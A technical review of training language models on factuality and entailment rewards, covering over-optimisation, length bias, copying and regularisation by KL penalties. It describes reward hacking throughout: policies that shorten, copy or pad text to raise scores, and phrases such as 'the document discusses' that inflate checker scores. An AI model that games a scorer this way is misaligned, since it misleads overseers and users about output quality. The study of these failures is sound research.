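# Regularising language models trained on factuality and entailment scores: length bias, copying and reward over-optimisation

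## Factuality scores as training rewards

Language models often write statements that their sources don't support, which researchers call hallucination. Checking for it by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic checkers that compare a generated text with a source, such as a news article or a few web pages, and return a factuality score, a number for how far the source supports the text. Researchers first used these scores to compare finished models and later used them as training rewards. During training, the model writes a text, the checker scores it, and the training procedure shifts the model toward texts that score well.

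Training on factuality scores works up to a point, but being supported by evidence is only one part of an answer's quality. A model pushed hard enough to raise its score can get worse at everything else. Its answers can become too short, copy the source, or include true statements that nobody asked for. Regularisation methods limit these effects through penalties for changing the model too much, extra rewards, multiple scorers, and finer-grained credit assignment. How well each method works depends on exactly what the score computes.

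### Two ways of scoring support

The simpler kind of score rests on textual entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) if someone who accepts the text would conclude that the statement is true. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from BBC news. An article reports a recent decline in a company's earnings and mentions a warning from the year before. A summary written by T5, a Google language model, states that operating profits fell "for the second year in a row". This is plausible, but the article doesn't support it, so with the article as premise and the summary as hypothesis, the right verdict is "not entailed".

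To judge entailment, Roit and colleagues used a classifier, a large T5 model that other researchers had trained on labelled premise–hypothesis pairs. It outputs "1" for entailed and "0" for not entailed, and the entailment score is the probability it assigns to "1". For evaluation, a probability above 0.5 counts as entailed. For training, they used the logarithm of the probability, so most of the reward a model can gain comes from avoiding outputs that the classifier confidently rejects. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1 adds 2.3 points of reward, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.7.

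One number for a whole text is crude once the text runs to several paragraphs. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that a single ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. So they split each text into atomic facts (short statements that carry one piece of information each), checked every fact against Wikipedia, and took the fraction that passed:

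factual precision = supported facts ÷ all facts in the text

In Min and colleagues' opening example, one biography scores 66.7% and another 10.0%, while a rule requiring every fact to be supported would give both zero. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so they automated it. A language model splits the text into facts, a retriever fetches passages for each fact, and a second language model judges from those passages whether the fact is true. For each of the three systems they tested, the best variant of this estimator came within two percentage points of the human score. However, that score is an average over many texts, and they warn that individual judgments are less reliable. This matters little for ranking models but more for training them, because training uses the score of each text.

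Most writing is less dense in checkable facts than biographies are, and a splitter that extracts everything will produce items like "3.2 is a number", which *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found in an earlier tool's output. The paper's metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, meaning descriptions of a single event or state with enough detail to look up, and skips advice, opinion and fiction. It searches Google for each claim, and a language model reads up to ten results and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

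VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported if the search results either contradict it or are inconclusive. Human annotators who checked 320 claims against the search results found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, so an unsupported claim is usually one that the search results neither support nor contradict.

Factual precision takes no account of what a text leaves out, as Min and colleagues themselves pointed out: a model that writes fewer facts, or declines to answer, may score higher. VeriScore therefore combines precision with a form of recall. Let *S* be the number of supported claims, *P* the precision, and *K* the median number of claims that models write for prompts of that kind. Then

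*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1) and *F*₁ = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Suppose *K* is 20. A response with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.25, so its *F*₁ is 0.4. A response with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, gets 0.89. VeriScore is still in use, for example as the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), where GPT-5 extracts and checks the claims. People who train on VeriScore often use its precision alone, or add their own term for detail.

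### From score to reward

Training on a score is a form of reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, samples an output for a prompt, and the scorer returns a number, called the reward. An update to the policy's parameters then makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the process repeats with new samples. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no example answers written by people, but it does need a fast scorer. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) had to cut that to under five seconds before they could train on it in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*.

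The update itself comes in several versions.

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each reward with what a second network, the critic, predicted, and reinforces outputs that beat the prediction. It also limits how far any one update can move the policy.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) does without the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one against the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation.
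- DPO (direct preference optimisation) samples nothing during training. It learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. A factuality score can decide which is which.

Suppose four answers in a GRPO group have factual precisions of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the first answer gets an advantage of +1.4, the middle two get 0, and the last gets −1.4. In the standard version, every token (a word or piece of a word) receives its answer's advantage, whether it is in a good sentence or a bad one.

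Left alone, any of these procedures will chase the reward wherever it leads. The usual restraint is to tie the policy to the model from which training started, the reference model. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, write the objective in its common form:

maximise E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* an output sampled from the policy π, *r* the reward, and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It can be estimated by sampling outputs from the policy and averaging the logarithm of how many times likelier each one is under the policy than under the reference model. The result is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. At 6 nats, the policy's outputs are typically about 400 times likelier under the policy than under the reference model.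 That is a modest difference for a whole paragraph, since the differences accumulate over every token.

The first term pushes the policy toward text that the checker accepts, and the second keeps it close to the reference model. An entailment reward doesn't measure grammar, relevance, or whether a summary mentions the main event, but the reference model already handles these reasonably well, and staying near it preserves them. The weight β controls the balance between the two terms. With β at zero, only the reward counts, and with a very large β, the policy barely moves. In between, the optimum is the reference model with its probabilities tilted toward high-reward outputs. Chen, Asai and colleagues used 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for a smaller one, while Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used 0.04. These values aren't directly comparable because the effect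 of β depends on the size of the reward.

The penalty is also indiscriminate. A useful correction and a bad habit cost the same if they move the probabilities by the same amount.

### Over-optimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the reference point for most later work on what happens when a policy is optimised too hard against a reward. The OpenAI researchers studied preference rewards, which are scores from a model trained to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Such a model is a proxy for human judgment, and repeatedly asking humans to check where it fails is expensive. The researchers therefore replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those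 labels, then optimised policies against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Over-optimisation is the stage after the gold score peaks, when the proxy score is still rising but the quality it is meant to measure has stopped improving or is falling.

Gao and colleagues plotted the curves against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and found that simple formulas fit. They tried two ways of applying pressure. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws *n* outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing *a* and *b* for the fitted constants, the gold score relative to the starting policy is

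best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* (*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* (*a* − *b* log *d*)

In both formulas, *a* determines the early gains and *b* the damage from over-optimisation. Under best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL. The best-of-*n* formula was proposed from data with *n* up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000 (about 10 nats).

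Larger proxies had a smaller *b*. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at almost the same KL.

If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, well-behaved random noise, optimising the proxy raises the gold score more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it fall. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, and if signal and noise have equal variance, only half of each proxy gain is real. Gao and colleagues therefore looked for another cause of the decline, mainly in texts unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained against it will keep lengthening its answers after the extra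 words have stopped helping. They mention seeing this in related experiments, where the policy produced very long answers when short ones would have been preferable.

They also varied the KL penalty, which they had set to zero in their other experiments. In their set-up, the penalty acted like early stopping. A penalised run ended at a lower KL, but its gold score at any given KL was no better than that of an unpenalised run. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

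These results all come from GPT-3 models and an artificial judge, and are best read as a starting point. The most recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), repeats the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It confirms the square-root rise and shows how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the data behind the proxy, which the 2022 work had left open. With *M* preference comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Ten times as much data therefore allows only about 2.3 more nats of useful movement, and going further risks over-optimisation.

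The same qualitative pattern should hold for factuality scores, since an entailment classifier is also a learned proxy and a policy can produce text unlike the classifier's training data. But there is no reason to expect the same constants in the formulas, or even the same curve. A preference model is trained to predict overall quality, and it fails on text unlike its training data. A factuality score measures only one property of a text by design, so it can be perfectly accurate and still rise while the text gets worse.

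### Measuring what the score leaves out

Trainers therefore can't use the factuality score to judge the side effects of optimising it, and they need to track other measures as well. The simplest is output length, in words or tokens. The change in length during training is called length drift.

For copying, the standard measures come from Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, a study of how news editors write summaries. Their procedure walks through the summary from left to right and, at each point, marks the longest run of words that also occurs in the article. Each run is a fragment *f* with a length |*f*|, and for a summary of |*S*| words

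coverage = (1/|*S*|) · Σ |*f*| and density = (1/|*S*|) · Σ |*f*|²

Coverage is the share of a summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the article. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, counting zero for words that weren't copied. A ten-word summary with one copied run of three words and another of four has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16)/10 = 2.5. Density is the better sign of wholesale copying because it distinguishes long quotations from scattered words. Ten single words picked from all over the article and one ten-word quotation both have a coverage of 1, but their densities are 1 and 10.

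Pham and colleagues use a stricter measure, the copy share, which is the fraction of words in verbatim matches of at least five words. The summary with runs of three and four words would have a copy share of zero. They also test for vacuous sentences by giving the checker the question in place of the source passages. If the checker still accepts a sentence, that sentence needed no evidence. Their example is "The song was released", in reply to a question about a song.

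Detail level is the number of supported claims in a text. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues prefer this count to VeriScore's recall, which depends on a somewhat arbitrary constant, *K*. They also distinguish it from length, since a model can always lengthen an answer with false claims. The last measure is win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge (now usually another language model) prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50 per cent means no change.

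With these in hand one can name the ways in which training on factuality scores tends to go wrong.

Entailment and precision rewards usually make a model's outputs shorter, because one correct fact has the same 100% precision as fifty and is far easier to get right. Rewards that count supported claims usually make outputs longer, as do preference rewards.

Training on a factuality score can lead a model to copy its source, because a copied sentence is almost automatically supported. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO and no KL penalty to raise the share of supported sentences. On one question-answering set, the score rose from 87 to 99. The copy share rose from 39% to 73% while answers shrank from 74 words to 14, so copying and shortening can easily occur together. The share of expected short answers that the responses contained fell from 45.5% to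 27.6%.

The model can also pad its text with vacuous sentences or with facts that are true but irrelevant. In an early run by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long list of correct statements about immigration law. The answer scored high on both precision and detail level. Catching this kind of answer requires a measure such as a win rate.

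## Why these scores favour short, copied or padded text

A model can raise its factuality score without writing better text for two reasons. First, the scorer has to combine its judgements of many claims into one number, and every way of doing so rewards some change in length or content, even if each judgement is correct. Second, scorers are usually trained models that learn shortcuts from their training data, such as accepting a sentence because its words occur in the source. A more accurate checker would remove these shortcuts but not the bias introduced by combining the judgements.

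### The arithmetic of combining claims

Suppose a text makes *n* claims, and the source supports each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. A perfect entailment judge accepts the text only if every claim holds, which happens with probability *p*ⁿ. The expected share of supported claims is *p* at any length, and the expected number of supported claims is *np*. With *p* at 0.9:

| Claims in the text | Chance that all are supported | Expected share supported | Expected number supported |
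|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 18 |

A whole-text entailment score therefore pushes toward shorter text. If the classifier's probability for a text with *n* claims behaves like *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that each claim holds, the logarithmic reward that Roit and colleagues used is *n* log *p*. Each claim then lowers the reward by 0.01 if it is 99% likely to hold, 0.11 at 90% and 0.69 at 50%. No claim raises the reward, so the policy gains by deleting claims, starting with the doubtful ones. If the text has to be a certain length, filling it with copied sentences and truisms lowers the reward least. Real classifiers don't multiply probabilities this neatly, but a long text contains more claims that could lower the score.

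The table shows the share of supported claims as unaffected by length, which is true only when all claims are equally reliable. If a text has ten claims and eight are supported, its precision is 0.80. Deleting the two unsupported claims raises precision to 1.0, and it stays there if seven of the supported claims are deleted too. Adding ten trivially true claims to the original text raises precision to 18 out of 20, or 0.90. In general, adding a claim raises expected precision if that claim is more likely to be supported than the text's current average, and deleting a claim raises it if that claim is less likely to be. Applying this rule repeatedly leaves only the claim most likely to be supported.

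Padding the text with the ten truisms raises its precision, but a perfect entailment judge still rejects it because the two false claims are still there.

Short texts also have more variable precision. If each claim has a probability *p* = 0.9 of being correct, a one-claim answer gets a perfect score 90% of the time and a ten-claim answer only 35% of the time. A trainer who samples both short and long answers and keeps the best-scoring one will mostly keep short answers, even though both have the same average precision.

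Counting supported claims instead favours longer text, because any claim with some chance of being right, even a guess, adds to the expected count. A trainer can subtract a penalty λ for each unsupported claim, so that a claim with probability *p* of being supported adds *p* − λ(1 − *p*) to the expected score. Including the claim then raises the expected score only if *p* exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.5 for λ = 1 and 0.9 for λ = 9. This deters guessing, but each truism still earns full credit. VeriScore's *F*₁ behaves like a count until the text reaches *K* supported claims, after which only precision affects the score.

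### Longer answers do contain more errors

The table treats the twentieth claim as being as reliable as the first. If later claims are less reliable, marking long texts down is partly justified, but earlier studies disagreed on whether they are. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, changing only the requested length. Their checker looked up each atomic fact on Wikipedia and then, if it found no support there, on Google. It agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 facts. Because it judges facts one at a time, the length of the whole answer is unlikely to affect its judgments.

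Length had a real but small effect on factual precision. For the biographies, precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the facts in the 400 extra words of a long biography are still supported. A model that cut its biographies from 500 words to 100 would then gain four points of precision but lose nearly four-fifths of its true statements.

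A whole-text score would greatly exaggerate the difference. Suppose the short biography makes ten claims and the long one fifty, with errors independent of each other. A perfect judge that accepted a biography only if it contained no errors would accept 57% of the short ones and under 1% of the long ones. Most of that drop comes from the number of claims, because the judge would still accept only 6% of the long biographies if precision stayed at 94.5%.

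Zhao and colleagues also tested three explanations for the decline. One was that early mistakes lead to later ones. They planted a mistake in the opening sentence, such as a changed date of birth for Harrison Ford, and had the model continue. The precision of the rest barely changed, at 91.2% with the mistake and 90.8% without it. Another explanation was that accuracy is harder to maintain after a long preceding text. They had the model write 200 words on a person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the early-life section from 100 words to about 400 lowered the precision of the career section only from 92.5% to 92.3%.

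Precision did depend on how much the model had to write about one topic. It was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher when each answer covered two topics in 200 words each than when it covered one of them in 400 words. The study concludes that the model uses up the facts it knows well and then turns to less certain ones, an effect it calls facts exhaustion.

On this account, a model should respond to a factuality reward by writing somewhat less, since the last facts it adds tend to be its least reliable. Precision doesn't indicate where to stop. However, the experiment covers only one model writing from memory. A summariser has the article in front of it and probably won't run out of reliable facts so quickly. Its true accuracy may therefore decline less with length, and more of any link between length and score may come from the scorer.

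### Shortcuts in entailment data

For SNLI, a widely used training set for entailment classifiers, crowd workers read an image caption (the premise) and wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true (neutral), and one that was definitely false (a contradiction). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise, it should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is right 34% of the time, but it was right 67% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar set that covers more genres, it was right 54% of the time, against 35% for the most common label.

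Hypothesis length was one of the clues to the label. In SNLI, 60% of entailed hypotheses had seven tokens or fewer, while the median neutral one had nine. About half of the hypotheses with five tokens or fewer were entailed, and half of those with twelve or more were neutral. The pattern was weaker in MultiNLI.

The wording of the hypotheses also helped predict their labels. Entailed hypotheses contained generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least". Negations such as "nobody" and "never" indicated contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues think the workers took shortcuts, since the easiest way to write a sentence that must be true is to remove detail from the caption. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors". A classifier that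 learns from such data what entailed text looks like will expect it to be short and vague, and a policy trained against that classifier can learn to write that way.

Some workers apparently wrote hypotheses by deleting words from the caption. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is entailed roughly 96% of the time. A classifier can therefore do very well on these pairs by checking only whether the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, ignoring who did what to whom. It would then accept "the contractor sued the bank" as entailed by an article about the bank suing the contractor.

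Gururangan and colleagues tested whether trained classifiers depended on such clues by splitting the SNLI test set into pairs the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and pairs it had got wrong. The best of three full classifiers scored 93% on the first group and 73% on the second. All three are old, and newer ones probably do better, but people still use entailment models trained partly on MultiNLI inside factuality scorers.

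The length clue doesn't carry over to every dataset, though. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) found that hypotheses in a set of clinical sentences averaged 5.6 tokens when entailed or contradictory and 5.2 when neutral, which is too close to be useful. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) found little or no link between length and label in pairs built from questions and answers about films. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a set about Southeast Asian cultures, entailed hypotheses tend to be longer. A rule that labels the longest hypothesis as entailed, the middle one as a contradiction and the shortest as neutral gets 39% right on the standard version.

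A classifier's learned length bias can therefore favour longer text, shorter text or neither, depending on its training data. Trainers would have to measure it for the classifier they use, for instance by scoring texts of different lengths whose claims are all known to be true. The pressure from *p*ⁿ, by contrast, always favours shorter text.

### Grounding or copying

A checker is right to give copied summaries high scores, since the source supports them, but this becomes a problem if the checker recognises little else. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) tested two trained checkers for this problem. FactCC was trained to spot errors using article sentences that a program had altered, and DAE checks whether the article supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. The tests used news summaries that 16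 systems had written and people had already rated for faithfulness to the article.

FactCC's scores had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings and 0.59 with density, the measure of how long the copied runs are. For DAE the figures were 0.38 and 0.76. Both checkers correlated much more strongly with copying than with human judgment. Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC, even though computing it only requires matching strings of words. Two checkers for dialogue replies based on Wikipedia passages showed the same pattern.

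These correlations don't show whether the scores measure support or copying, because text that copies more usually is better supported. Durmus and colleagues cite an earlier paper led by Ladhak, *Faithful or Extractive?*, for this point. Comparing systems that copy about equally can separate the two. If one system still makes fewer unsupported statements, copying can't explain the difference, and a checker that measures support should be able to identify that system.

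They approximated this test by separating out the systems that people had rated above 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness and that had a density below 30. That limit is generous for systems described as abstractive (writing their own sentences). For each pair of systems, they checked whether a score ranked the more faithful one higher.

| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
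|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Classifier trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

Both checkers appear to perform well across all systems, but among the 16 that copied little and were still faithful, they picked the wrong system more often than the right one. So few systems yield few pairs, which makes the exact percentages uncertain, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample alone.

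Durmus and colleagues tried a remedy, shown in the last row of the table. They trained an entailment classifier on FactCC's data and attached a second component that learned to predict density from the classifier's internal representation of the text. During training they reversed the second component's learning signal, which pushed the classifier toward representations that carry less information about density. The correlation with density fell to 0.28. An otherwise identical classifier without the second component ranked only 28% of the abstractive pairs correctly, so the reversed signal accounts for the improvement. Even so, the new classifier's 59% isn't far above chance, and they didn't train a policy against it.

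The same comparison applies to a policy during training. If its factuality score and density rise together, a system that copies as much as the policy now does is a better baseline than the original model, which copied less. At the extreme, that system could be a program that returns the first three sentences of the article, which would get an excellent factuality score with no training.

### Scores for empty text

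Surface features also explain much of what newer checkers measure. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six of them. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers found in the source with those found in the summary. SummaC-Conv is based on entailment. UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models fine-tuned to score text, and the sixth checker was GPT-4, prompted to give a rating.

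One study first gave a small neural network only shallow features, including word overlap with the source, the share of new words, and conciseness (the length of the source divided by the length of the summary). After training on human labels from other datasets, the network judged factual consistency about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, but not as well as AlignScore, MiniCheck or GPT-4. The study then trained the network to predict these checkers' scores. Its predictions had a moderate to strong correlation with the real scores, weakest for UniEval and GPT-4. SummaC-Conv's scores had the strongest link to conciseness, with shorter summaries scoring higher.

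As Ramprasad and Wallace point out, this shows only that the checkers might rely on such features. To test this, the two researchers edited summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with the source. Some edits fixed the errors, and others left them in place. GPT-4, MiniCheck and AlignScore responded most to the corrections, while QuestEval's average score didn't change.

Another edit added an irrelevant sentence from the source to the faulty summary. This raised most checkers' scores, often by at least as much as correcting the error did, with the largest gains for QuestEval and SummaC-Conv. MiniCheck and GPT-4 gained less from the added sentence than from a correction. The paper treats the higher scores as a fault because the original error is still there. But any score that averages over sentences or claims has to rise when a supported one is added, so averaging explains part of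 the effect.

Rephrasing a summary with negations lowered its scores from all the checkers, even though its meaning stayed the same. This fits the link between negation and contradiction in SNLI, but that link can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also gave lower scores without special training on entailment labels for this task.

Next they looked for phrases that would raise scores on their own. They built one, "the document discusses", from word pairs that were unusually common in the fifth of summaries each checker scored highest. They also wrote sentences that only assert consistency, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither kind of phrase contains any information about the document's subject. Yet SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck scored these phrases more than 0.2 points higher, on average, than the real summaries. Appending a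 phrase to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting the errors did. On 115 summaries for which they knew which model had written each one, the phrases by themselves raised scores three to eight times as much as switching from a small summarisation model to a large one.

Their hand-picked examples give some idea of how the trick works. The last column below is a calculation from their figures.

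| Checker | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score is what plain averaging would give. Their learned fault is that they score an empty phrase as nearly certain, and averaging that score with the false claim's score raises the result. For the other two, the combined score is higher than the average, so the phrase seems to raise the score by more than averaging would. Four chosen examples can't establish this in general, but they suggest that the two causes work together.

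Not all padding raised scores. Adding a stock sentence about complex topics requiring "a multifaceted approach" lowered them for every checker. QuestEval was mostly unaffected by the phrases that raised other checkers' scores, but this is not very reassuring because it didn't respond to corrections either. GPT-4 was the most robust. Adding the phrases lowered its scores, and in several cases where the researchers asked for an explanation, it identified the phrase as misleading. It still gave inflated scores when a disclaimer that interpretations may differ replaced the whole summary. Its ratings were also fairly similar with and without the source document, which suggests that it was judging partly from what it already knew.

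Splitting a text into atomic facts doesn't prevent this kind of inflation, because the facts can be trivial. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *CORE* that repeating "Biden is a human" ten times earns perfect factual precision. To see how far a model could take this, they wrote a few example biographies made of trivial statements and a few that repeated easy facts. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model, to generate many more in each style, then fine-tuned models on the results.

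Mistral-7B had a FActScore of 54.0% with ordinary biographies, 83.0% when trained on trivial statements and 78.0% when trained on repetitive text. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% with trivial statements, far higher than Mistral-7B with ordinary biographies. It scored only 35.4% with repetition, probably because a model has to generate at least one true statement about a person before it can repeat it. Trivial statements also raised the score from SAFE, a checker that uses Google instead of Wikipedia, from 61.7% to 84.8%.

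CORE, their remedy, is a filter between the step that extracts claims and the step that checks them. It starts from a list of statements that are true of nearly anyone in the domain, such as "X is a person" or "X exists", and gives each claim *c* a weight based on how surprising it would be to someone who knew only those:

weight(*c*) = −log *P*(*c* | the obvious statements)

A claim that is 90% likely given the obvious statements weighs about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely weighs 4.6. CORE then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim entails another. It drops claims that follow from the obvious statements and keeps only one claim from each group of paraphrases. An entailment classifier makes these decisions, so some of its errors carry over to the filter.

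With CORE, the FActScore of the ordinary biographies fell only from 54.0% to 49.6%, while the trivial ones dropped to 36.2% and the repetitive ones to 21.9%. GPT-2's trivial biographies fell to 0.7%. In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in a set of biographies and then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough added sentences, the falsified biographies scored higher than the originals on plain FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

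These experiments used models that had been shown how to cheat, so they establish what a policy could gain by cheating, but not whether it would learn to cheat by itself during reinforcement learning. CORE also discourages only padding, not short or copied answers.

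## A KL penalty on an entailment reward: summarisation with T5

The standard remedy for these biases is to keep the entailment reward and add a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Roit and colleagues tested this on one-sentence news summaries, having predicted that a policy would likely exploit the reward by copying or by leaving out detail. With an 11-billion-parameter T5, the summaries became shorter, and human raters judged them better. With a 220-million-parameter T5, the same approach produced summaries half the normal length.

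### The task and the reward

The main dataset, XSum, contains about 200,000 BBC articles. The opening sentence of each article serves as its summary, and the rest is the source. Opening sentences often contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, and earlier annotators found that only 20% of these sentences followed from the remaining text. A model that learns to imitate them therefore learns to add plausible details that the source may not contain.

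Roit and colleagues first fine-tuned T5 on XSum in the ordinary supervised way. The result was both the starting policy and the reference model. For an article *x* and a sampled summary *y*, the reward for the *n*th token is

*r*ₙ = (1 − α) · *e*ₙ + α · log[ π_ref(*y*ₙ) ÷ π(*y*ₙ) ]

Here *e*ₙ is the logarithm of the classifier's entailment probability if *y*ₙ is the last token, and zero otherwise. The classifier is meant for complete, grammatical sentences, so it can't score a summary before the end. The second term is the KL penalty. If the policy gives a word a probability of 40% and the reference model gives it 10%, the penalty for choosing that word is α × log 4, or about 1.4α. In practice, the researchers added up these penalties and applied the total to the summary as a whole, which made training more stable.

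The weights α and 1 − α translate easily into the usual β. Dividing the reward by 1 − α leaves the entailment score with a weight of one and gives the penalty a weight of

β = α ÷ (1 − α)

This division does not affect training, because the researchers rescaled the advantages in every batch to the same spread. Their weak penalty (α = 0.1) has a β of about 0.11, and their strong one (α = 0.2) has a β of 0.25.

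With this reward, the best possible policy multiplies each summary's probability under the reference model by *P* raised to the power 1/β, where *P* is the entailment probability, and then rescales the results to sum to one. The exponent is 9 under the weak penalty and 4 under the strong one. If the reference model mentions a man's age in half of its summaries, and the mention multiplies *P* by 0.9, the best policy would mention his age in 28% of summaries under the weak penalty and 40% under the strong one. If the mention halves *P*, the figures are 0.2% and 6%. Real training runs stop short of this optimum, but the example shows that a stronger penalty weakens the pressure to omit doubtful details without reversing it.

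The two variants also differ in sampling temperature, which makes them hard to compare. At a temperature of 1, a model samples words according to its own probabilities, while lower temperatures favour the likeliest words. The weak-penalty variant used a temperature of 1 and the strong-penalty variant used 0.3. (A table in the paper's appendix attaches these settings to the opposite variants, but the results fit the description in the main text.)

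Roit and colleagues also ran 11-billion-parameter models with α from 0.1 to 0.5 at both temperatures. Lowering α or raising the temperature made summaries shorter and more often entailed. The weak-penalty variant has both the lower α and the higher temperature, so comparing it with the other variant overstates the effect of the penalty alone.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) supports the basic trade-off with a simpler experiment. It trained T5-small on XSum with a reward that depended only on length. Weakening the KL penalty raised the reward but lowered the quality of the summaries, as judged by Google's PaLM 2.

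The main search by Roit and colleagues covered values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Their results therefore compare penalties of different strengths but don't show what the 11-billion-parameter model would have done without one (α = 0).

### Automatic scores on XSum

The table gives the test-set results for the 11-billion-parameter model. "Entailed" is the share of summaries that the classifier accepts. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary, which here is the article's original opening sentence.

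| Model | Entailed | Length in tokens | Coverage | Density | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, before reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 21.7 | 68.9% | 0.79 | 45.3 |
| Supervised, on entailed summaries only | 74.5% | 20.7 | 69.2% | 0.81 | 43.8 |
| Strong penalty | 83.2% | 20.1 | 72.1% | 0.91 | 44.8 |
| Weak penalty | 94.7% | 17.7 | 75.0% | 0.98 | 41.8 |

Both trained policies wrote shorter summaries than the supervised model, by 7% with the strong penalty and 18% with the weak one. The second row is a baseline without reinforcement learning. The researchers removed the 40% of training summaries that the classifier rejected, then fine-tuned T5 on the rest. This model's summaries were also shorter, by about one token, which suggests that the classifier tends to accept shorter summaries even when people wrote them.

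The policies didn't resort to copying. Density rose but stayed below 1, so the copied runs were still mostly single words. (These densities aren't directly comparable with those in the *Newsroom* study, which matched words differently.) Coverage rose by six points under the weak penalty, as one would expect if the policy dropped names and numbers that the article doesn't contain. The task also leaves little room for copying, since the reference model rarely copies and the output is a single sentence.

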